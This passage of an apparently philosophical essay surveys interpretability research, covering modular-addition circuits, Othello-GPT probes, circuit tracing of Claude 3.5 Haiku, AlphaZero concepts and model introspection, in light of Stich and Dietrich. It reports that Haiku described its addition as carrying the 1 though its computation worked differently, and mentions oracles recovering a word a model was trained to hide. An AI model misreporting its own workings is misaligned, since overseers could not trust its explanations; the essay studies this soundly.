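A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. To find out whether they carry a particular piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from the activations alone. If the probe is accurate, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a classifier could learn to tell the time of day from the shadows in a security camera's pictures, although the camera makes no use of that information. Researchers therefore also alter the activations so that the probe would give a different reading, let the network continue, and check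 whether its output changes as their interpretation predicts.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock that returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7 (120 − 113). The network practised on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this kind of late jump in accuracy "grokking".

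From the weights, the researchers worked out that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle. If the circle has 113 equal steps, going 100 steps and then another 20 takes you once round and on to step 7. The network first converts each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle. It then combines the two numbers by a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

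sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

With only one angle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The angles have the form *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

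The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply raised its error, while removing everything except the five lowered its error by 70%. They also found a sixth frequency in the numbers that enter the network, but the network's later stages hardly use it. A probe could presumably read this frequency, so an interpreter who relied on probes alone might wrongly include it in her explanation.

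The account also explained the sudden improvement. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the network got no better at sums it had not practised, but Nanda and colleagues could measure the circular method growing inside it alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on unpractised sums jumped only when further training removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the network's outputs would have thought it learned to add when accuracy jumped.

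Presumably none of the researchers adds by multiplying cosines. If they had asked themselves how they would do the sums, they would have ascribed the wrong intermediate contents to the network. They did need to know trigonometry, as one would expect from Dietrich's requirement of prior understanding.

Later work has found the circular method in some networks but not others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers changed the training settings and got networks that do the same sums by qualitatively different mechanisms. An interpreter therefore cannot assume that another network adds on a circle. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a very different kind of network, which generates images and does the sums with pictures in place of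 numbers. This network also combines periodic quantities by trigonometric identities.

### From "black" to "mine"

Interpreters of the second network corrected a natural first guess. In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no information about the rules, the colours or the existence of a board.

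After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only multiply the activations by fixed amounts and add them up, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so it was mostly reading something that the trained network had learned. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards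 that no legal game could produce.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a complicated form that a linear probe cannot decode. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the complication came from the choice of categories. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means that it belongs to the player whose turn it is. The linear probes' best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

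Converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is and reversing the answer on every second move. A weighted sum cannot do this, but a small nonlinear probe can. The earlier probe had been doing part of the conversion itself, and the interpreters had attributed the complexity of that conversion to the network.

The new categories also made interventions simpler. To change a disc's owner, the researchers only had to add a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. They then counted errors, meaning legal moves the network missed and illegal ones it included. The network's original predictions had an average of 2.723 errors when compared with the altered board. The older intervention reduced this to 0.12 and the new one to 0.10.

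The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to show which interpretation is better. An interpreter who says "black" can predict the network's moves about as well if she keeps track of the turns. The network's intermediate steps provide better evidence. Nanda and colleagues traced what each part of the network is connected to, much as an engineer would to work out what an ambiguous circuit does. They found that some parts draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, switching between the two sets of moves at each turn. This makes sense if the network sorts discs by whose turn it is, and would be puzzling if it sorted them by colour.

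A person who imagined herself playing Othello might have thought of "mine" sooner than one who imagined watching, so comparison with oneself could have helped generate guesses. But Othello-GPT has no side in the game. It predicts both players' moves in turn, and nobody trained it to win. "Mine" is probably useful to it because labelling the board that way makes the rules for a legal move the same on every turn.

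The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over, which neither set of probes had tested for. Its representation of the board does not explain everything it does, because from about the 30th move onwards it often computes the legal moves before the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. Altering the represented board still changed the network's predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

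*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a case of information that a network carries but does not use. The study repeated the experiment on smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A probe could read the board from the activations of a one-layer version about as well as from the first layer of the full network. But interventions showed that the one-layer version did not use this information to choose its moves, while a four-layer version did.

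### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two studies of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku works, including how it does mental arithmetic. Large networks are harder to read than the two small ones because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku, using up to 30 million components called features. Only a few hundred features are active at any point in a text, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then draw an "attribution graph" showing which features influenced one another and the output for a particular input.

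The graph for "36+59=" contains two main routes to the answer. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they drew the graph for the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but developed its own way of adding separately.

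In this case, relying on resemblance would have misled the interpreter twice. If she had gone by how she was taught arithmetic, she would have concluded that the model carried the 1, and the model's reply, in her own language, would have seemed to confirm it.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing some of the features. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as though the model had added 9 to 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, which ends as though the model had added 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment supports the claim that the model works out the size and the last digit of the sum separately, but the labels do not fully predict what happens when one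 route fails.

Stronger evidence for the label "6 plus 9" comes from texts that do not look like sums. For example, the feature is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The label therefore fits the feature's activity in both a sum and a bibliography.

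The researchers could also ascribe contents that the input never mentions. They gave the model a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with a headache, high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. The description did not mention preeclampsia, but features for the condition were active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would point to a disorder of the bile system.

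In another case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a different company's model.

### What the graphs leave out

These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. On their measure of error, the imitation differed from the original activity by 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by about 11.5% for a smaller research model. When they ran the smaller model with the imitation in place of the original parts, its most likely next word matched the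 original's only half the time, on a test that left out easy cases.

None of these numbers measures how much of a model's activity remains unexplained. A feature can help reproduce the activity accurately and still have no clear meaning to anyone. The graphs also treat one part of the calculation as given, so they show what information passes from one word to another but not why the model moved it there. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to happen in that part.

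The work was also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it took a few hours to understand the graph for an input of only tens of words. *ADAG* has since automated much of the labelling and grouping of features, which people had done by hand in the Texas example. This saves labour, but it does not correct an inaccurate graph. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses the graph of the medical diagnosis as evidence about how the model reached its answer, but cautions that the graph reconstructs the model only approximately.

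How the researchers chose their examples matters more for comparing Stich with Dietrich than the size of the error does. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. People label features with words they already have and publish the graphs they can understand, so the published cases are likely to be ones in which the model's states match human concepts. Stich could say he would expect this, since in his view interpreters succeed where the subject resembles them.

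This objection does not invalidate the successes. The researchers chose their labels before they measured the effects of their interventions, so a bad label could have failed the test. Human concepts can also describe a nonhuman method, as they do for the network that adds with cosines. But the objection does limit what one can conclude from the other three-quarters of the inputs, because an unreadable graph does not show whether the tools were too crude or the model was using contents for which nobody has a concept.

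### Learning from AlphaZero

To test whether people can grasp contents they do not already have, researchers need a machine that has contents people lack. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is one such machine. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

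They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to someone else and that helps the learner with a task. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across its units. They searched for the simplest directions that were associated with AlphaZero's plans over several moves, then tested whether each concept was new and teachable. A new concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and a teachable one had to help another program that did not yet have it.

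The researchers used the remaining concepts to choose chess positions as puzzles. The four grandmasters tried to solve some, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the queen's side.

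This result bears on Dietrich's requirement that interpreters already understand the functions they ascribe. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from the machine, much as a tribe without arithmetic might learn addition from a calculator. But they were already close to understanding it. Schut and colleagues chose top players because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach, and a beginner shown the same positions would presumably learn very little. If shared skill is a kind of resemblance, the experiment needed a good deal of it, though people can acquire this kind by study.

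The evidence that the players learned AlphaZero's own concepts is less direct. Only four players took part, and success was measured by agreement with AlphaZero's moves. A grandmaster could improve by learning something more general, such as that AlphaZero often regroups slowly instead of capturing immediately. She could also learn to find the right moves without being able to say what idea lay behind them. She would then have the skill but could not yet ascribe the corresponding content to AlphaZero.

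### Whether interpreters need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for what machines represent. To support this, the paper cites the AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on. It assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, and does not argue for this at length. One of its examples is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the paper suggests that it came from a general concept that people still do not understand.

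A familiar word can also make a machine seem more human than it is. In 2017 researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's category its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by "sentiment". This is good advice for interpreters who tend to compare every subject with themselves.

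They also show how one might teach a language model a new word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. One of their words makes the model control the length of its answers. Another stands for the model's own notion of a good answer, so people can use it in a request and see what answer the model gives.

Their argument supports a weaker claim than their title makes. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept if the description is long enough, but they object that long descriptions are clumsy. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that existing words are inconvenient for discussing AI, not that people can't use them to understand it.

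The AlphaZero study fits the weaker claim. It says that communicating such concepts might require new language, but it avoided this problem by showing the grandmasters examples. It also reports that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, which suggests that a patient player could describe them in ordinary chess terms. Interpreting Othello-GPT did not require a new word either, because better existing words were available than the ones its first interpreters used.

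Machines are not the only things we need new words to describe. "Furrel" and "edgedow" name categories that ordinary English lacks, and anthropologists borrow the Nuer's own terms for the same reason. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for something is not the same as understanding it. If an interpreter can say only that a state represents whatever her new word stands for, she has labelled the state without saying what its content is. The word becomes useful once she can say when it applies and what follows from it, which at first she will have to do in words she already has. She needs to study the machine to do this, but she doesn't need to resemble it.

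Hewitt and colleagues also predict that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines become more capable. Some concepts might then be impossible to describe in a way that a person could follow. The AlphaZero study could not have found such a limit, because the researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to another program and tested those on some of the world's best grandmasters. If they had also tested the concepts they discarded and the grandmasters had learned nothing, it would still have been hard to tell whether the concepts were beyond human understanding or the puzzles were badly chosen.

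## Experiments that vary how far interpreter and subject resemble each other

Researchers who use language models as interpreters can vary how closely the interpreter resembles its subject, whereas a biologist cannot make herself more like an ant. Researchers pick one model as the target and train a second model on thousands of correct examples to describe or predict it. They also train a copy of the target on the same examples, then compare the two on new questions. If resemblance helps an interpreter, the copy should do better. They can also test interpreters that fall between these two in resemblance, such as an earlier release of the target.

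### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict small details of their own answers. A model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers quoted the same words and asked for the second letter of the answer the model would give, so the correct reply was "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

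Before training, the models did about as badly as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. They tested all the models on sets of prompts not used in training.

| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
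| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model in general. More examples would probably not have helped, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would answer and then picking out the letter, much as Goldman's interpreter runs her own decision-making system and reads off the result. This would explain why the models failed to predict the tone of a film review they would write. A review is probably too long to simulate before giving a one-word reply.

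The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time, although nobody had shown it any predictions about its new behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would respond to a user's "Are you sure?" by changing its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

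### Consulting one's own grammar

Any model resembles itself perfectly, so it may predict itself well because of that resemblance and not because it has special access to its own workings. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate these two explanations. Their main test is similar to Harris's example of the English speaker who predicts other people's judgments of grammar by consulting her own.

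One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, such as one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. A researcher can find out which sentence a model prefers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, or she can ask it which is better English. If the model's answers draw on its own knowledge of grammar, they should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

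The study compared 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's replies matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25, and they matched those of a near-identical model about as well. In general, the more alike two models were, the better the replies of one matched the probabilities of the other, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word of a text, even for strings of nonsense that have no correct continuation.

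Song and colleagues think resemblance may also explain the earlier result, since Binder's team did not control for it. But Song's team, unlike Binder's, did not train the models to predict themselves, so the two experiments are not quite comparable. Taking the results together, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. This access need not involve awareness of how the model processes them.

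On Stich's account, an interpreter must resemble the subject but need not be the subject, so he would expect the gradual effect of similarity. But the effect was small, with a correlation about 0.03 lower for unrelated models than for a model paired with itself.

### Putting activations into words

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what goes on inside a network. (This is a different Li from the one who trained Othello-GPT.) If a feature of the target is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, the researchers insert the feature's list of numbers into the interpreter's input as though it were a word, and train the interpreter to reply "city names". They took the correct labels from an automated procedure based on the texts on which each feature is active.

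The target was Llama-3.1-8B. After training, each interpreter described features that were not in its training data, and another language model graded these descriptions against the labels. The interpreters also described whole activations, which they had not been trained to do. The score for this task measures how well someone could predict the target's activity from the description.

| Interpreter | Similarity to the target's activity | New features (out of 100) | Whole activations (out of 100) |
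|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter trained in advance | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter not trained in advance | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Look-up of the nearest labelled feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as the target and a very similar training history, did as well as the target. As in Song's experiment, the advantage seems to come from close similarity to the target, with little or nothing added by being the same model. Li and colleagues instead conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

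The last row of the table comes from a simple program that finds the most similar feature in the training examples and repeats its label. It does not resemble a language model at all, yet on whole activations it beat both Qwen and the much larger Llama. It could compare the target's numbers directly with other numbers from the target, while the two models had to learn to convert those numbers into a usable form. Much of their difficulty may therefore have been with the format.

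In another test, the interpreters predicted what would happen if researchers replaced some of a model's activity during one sentence with its activity during another. For example, the researchers might take activity from "Rome is the capital of" and put it into "Paris is the capital of". When the target was Qwen, Qwen predicted the exact result 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. When the target was Llama, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. But a version of Qwen that was not given the inserted activity still scored 59.9% at predicting Qwen, which is better than Llama did with access to it. So most of Qwen's advantage did not come from reading its own activity, and may have come from simulating how it would respond to the text.

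### Readers from another family

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested these oracles on tasks such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the usual oracle is a copy of the target model with some further training. Its successes therefore cannot show whether an interpreter needs to resemble the target.

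*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used one small model, Qwen3-4B, to interpret activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. For each target model, the researchers trained an adapter that converts the target's activations into input for Qwen. Qwen then answered questions about a text the target had processed, such as what a person's profession was, without being given the text.

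On a measure of how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones, Qwen scored 0.369 when reading Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama scored 0.379 when reading itself. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, scored 0.388. Across several targets, self-reading was usually a little better, but the study calls the two methods "largely comparable".

A language model can sometimes answer questions of this kind without reading any activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some existing tests, an interpreter could do as well from the target's input text alone. The later study withheld the text and also tried removing the activations. Without the activations, Qwen still classified texts fairly well, presumably because it had learned what sort of answer to expect, but it became much worse at finding particular facts,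 so it had been reading something in the activations. As with an accurate probe, however, it may have been reading information that the target carries but does not use.

### What else differs between the interpreters

An interpreter that resembles its target usually has other advantages too, such as shared training data. Two models trained on much the same text will often give the same answers, so each could predict the other by answering for itself, even if they worked differently inside. Comparing models that differ only in their random starting point would not separate the effect of shared data from that of similar design, because such models share both. Researchers would need to compare models of one design trained on different texts with models of different designs trained on the same text.

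*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models have a great deal in common. It asked several models to predict their own behaviour, then checked whose behaviour each answer fitted. A model's own answers scored +0.24 as predictors of its behaviour, while the average of the other models' answers about themselves scored +0.35. Averaging removes some random error, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a model that assumes others are like itself will often be right about them without reading their internal states.

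The target also has an advantage in format, because it can take in its own activations directly, while a model that uses longer lists of numbers needs a converter. Training the converter in advance raised the larger Llama's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Lists of the same length don't guarantee a shared format. According to the appendix to Li's study, Qwen3-8B and the target use lists of equal length, but their activations had almost nothing in common. A stricter control would be to scramble the target's activations by a fixed rule before showing them to the target, so that it had to learn a conversion too. If it then did no better than Qwen, its advantage had come from format.

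General ability can hide or mimic the effect of resemblance. Researchers usually control for this by swapping the roles of interpreter and target, as Binder's and Li's teams did. If each model is the better interpreter of itself, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. But ability can matter more than close resemblance. When Li's team made Gemma-2-9B the target, it scored 43.5 at describing its own features, Llama scored 34.5, and a version of Gemma-2-9B that Google had trained further to follow instructions scored 57.1.

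### Conflicting results in 2026

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" apparently misled the model, which made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

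The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict both itself and the other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the transcript, did about as well as models trained to predict themselves. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the target's activations, including activation oracles.

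A capable reader can often guess that a misleading name caused a mistake, but nobody can work out the second letter of Llama's next answer by reasoning. This may be why self-prediction helped in Binder's main experiment but not here or in the "Are you sure?" test. But this explanation does not fit every result. When Li's team gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", Qwen predicted exactly how it would answer without the hint 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

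Other recent studies find an advantage for self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model explained its current behaviour better than an outside model did, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds privileged access in leading models. A model would probably have an advantage over models of other families even if only resemblance mattered, so such an advantage does not show that being the same model adds anything.

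### Helpful and necessary resemblance

Resemblance could help an interpreter without being necessary. Similarly, someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but the Japanese speaker can learn it too.

The clearest evidence that resemblance helps is that a similar interpreter needs fewer training examples. After training on 0.8% of the labelled features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at describing itself, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. But a similar interpreter can take more computing time to train. In the study that used Qwen to read other model families, training the small Qwen to read a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model took less than half as much computing time as training Gemma to read itself, and the result was only slightly worse.

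Binder's experiment provides the best evidence that resemblance might be necessary, because extra examples did not help GPT-4o catch up with Llama. But GPT-4o saw only questions and answers. It could not examine Llama's workings, which Dietrich's interpreter would want to do, or run Llama to see its answers, which is how the researchers checked the predictions.

In all these experiments, researchers graded the interpreters by methods that did not rely on the interpreters themselves. They ran the target, changed its input or its activity, or looked at the texts that activated a feature. None of these methods requires anyone to resemble the target. They can still produce errors, and Li's team found that bad labels accounted for over 40 of the 100 lowest-scoring descriptions they checked. For example, a feature that was active on phrases such as "rather than" had been labelled "technical terms",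 although the trained interpreter had correctly described it as marking a contrast. The team found these errors by looking at the texts again, without needing an interpreter more like Llama.

Stich's view would gain support if interpreters became less accurate as they became less like the target, with ability, training data and format held equal, and if no amount of further evidence closed the gap. He would also expect different kinds of similarity to matter for different questions.

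Simulation theorists should expect resemblance to give an advantage mainly on questions that an interpreter can answer by running its own processes. They should also expect that when GPT-4o is wrong about Llama, it will tend to give the answer that would have been right about GPT-4o, just as people sometimes project their own reactions onto others. Researchers could easily check this from the two models' answers.

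Dietrich's view requires interpreters unlike their subject to match similar ones when given better evidence, a better converter or more ability. Qwen's readings of other model families fit this, as does the finding that self-trained models did not beat cross-trained ones at predicting the effects of edits. Binder's results fit the simulation view better. Li's scores fall as similarity falls, as Stich would expect, but training the converter in advance made up much of the difference, so the scores do not show a fixed limit on how well an unlike interpreter can do.

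The range of resemblance in these experiments is also narrow. Qwen and Llama are both language models that learned largely from human writing and give their descriptions in English, so they have far more in common than a biologist and an ant. Qwen's success at reading Llama is therefore weak evidence about how an interpreter much less like its subject would do. Human researchers' success in working out what small networks compute is better evidence on that point.

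The scores also don't show how people ascribe beliefs, since people don't learn to understand their friends from 30,000 graded examples of their behaviour. People might use a theory even if every successful model simulated its target, or simulate even if no model did. Stich could also accept all the scores, because his claim is about what a belief report means, not how an interpreter arrives at it.

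## Whether interpreted states amount to beliefs

An engineer can learn that a register holds the number 7 without supposing that it believes anything. Stich could therefore accept every success of the computational strategy, from calculators to language models, and still deny that anyone has ascribed a belief. If he is right, belief reports may depend on resemblance even though other descriptions of content do not, and he and Dietrich were largely discussing different practices.

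### Egan's question to Stich

"Is There a Role for Representational Content in Scientific Psychology?" (Egan 2009) responds to Stich. Egan accepts his account of everyday ascriptions, including that they are vague and depend on the context and the observer. She also agrees that the laws of a computational theory should not mention content. But psychologists want those laws to explain capacities such as seeing and reaching, which they describe by what people see and reach for. Egan thinks content connects the laws to the capacities.

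A theory of reaching that Egan discusses in *How to Think about Mental Content* shows why a theorist must connect the numbers in a computation to things in the world. On this theory, the brain computes the hand's position from joint angles and muscle signals, subtracts it from the target's position, and converts the difference into new joint angles. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (40, 60), in centimetres, the difference is (30, 40). A sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure if he knew where his ship and the treasure were in relation to his home port. So the subtraction explains how someone picks up a cup only when the theorist adds that one pair of numbers stands for the hand's position and the other for the cup's.

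Egan holds that content is useful here for the same reasons that led Stich to reject it. Presumably she means that an ascription that varies with people's interests is well suited to answering their questions.

Robert Cummins argued in 1989 that it is naive to expect everyday psychology, computational theories and neuroscience to share one notion of representation, because each uses representation to explain something different. He concluded that the content in computational theories is not the content of everyday belief reports.

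In *Replies to Critics*, Stich uses Cummins's point to defend his 1983 argument, which was only about everyday content. He uses Mrs. T to illustrate how everyday content differs from the content a modeller assigns. On Egan's account, someone modelling her vision assigns contents to her visual states according to what they track in her surroundings. Her memory loss would hardly affect what they track, so the modeller would describe them in exactly the same way before her illness and after it became severe, even though everyday reports of her beliefs changed a great deal over that time.

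However, the example compares a scientist's description of Mrs. T's vision with ordinary people's descriptions of her beliefs, so both the describer and the state described change. Ordinary people would also have kept saying that she saw the red button, and a scientist modelling her memory might well have changed his description as she forgot the facts. Stich may be right that there are two notions of content, but some of the contrast comes from the difference between seeing and believing.

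### What Stich conceded

In the same reply, Stich gives up his claim that scientific psychology has no use for everyday content. He had assumed, "rather naïvely" he says, that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories, but it did not. Psychologists who study errors of judgment talk about how people form beliefs and preferences. Others study how children come to understand other minds and why autistic children have difficulty with this, and they talk about beliefs and desires constantly. Stich insists that this work is scientific and says it is flourishing.

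Stich had expected content ascriptions to fail for people unlike the psychologist, such as very small children, yet he now says developmental psychology is one of the sciences doing well. He calls this a puzzle. Everyday practice may ascribe the same content to Einstein, a person with brain damage and a dog, although their internal states differ dramatically, and Stich does not know how psychologists avoid the trouble this should cause.

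One possible answer is that an experiment fixes the context in advance. In a well-known test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, then sees someone move the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where the doll will look for the marble. Two psychologists might disagree about how much a three-year-old understands about marbles but still agree that a child who points to the basket has ascribed a false belief to the doll.

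Stich hedges his concession because these psychologists may also be using notions of their own, and when he wrote, philosophers had hardly examined how the psychologists' explanations work. He has also come to distrust the evidence for his original analysis, which consisted of his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. Later research suggested that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's, as Hewson's experiment had already indicated for some of Stich's cases. His account of everyday belief reports may still be correct, but he no longer claims to have established it.

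Egan has meanwhile moved some way towards the younger Stich's view. According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* denies any substantive relation of representing, in everyday psychology as well as in science. She still thinks facts constrain what a theorist may ascribe. Her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* describes the features of the world that go with brain activity as objective determinants of content, though not as the content itself. But in a passage Chirimuuta quotes in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Egan grants that Stich was in a sense right, because a complete scientific explanation of our capacities would eventually do without content.

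Chirimuuta replies that one can take this view of scientists' models without extending it to everyday talk. This seems right. A physicist can explain how a ten-pound note burns without mentioning its value, even though the note did have that value.

### The Lisp variable

Dietrich also argues that symbols inside a computer have meaning for the computer itself. In his Lisp example, the computer must look up "x" to evaluate (+ x 1), because "+" is not defined for letters. It finds "6", by which Dietrich means the numeral, a piece of Lisp, and not the number that people take it to represent. He concludes that the machine treats "x" as denoting "6", so "x" has a meaning for the machine and not only for the people who use it. If so, philosophers were wrong to think that computers work only on the form of symbols.

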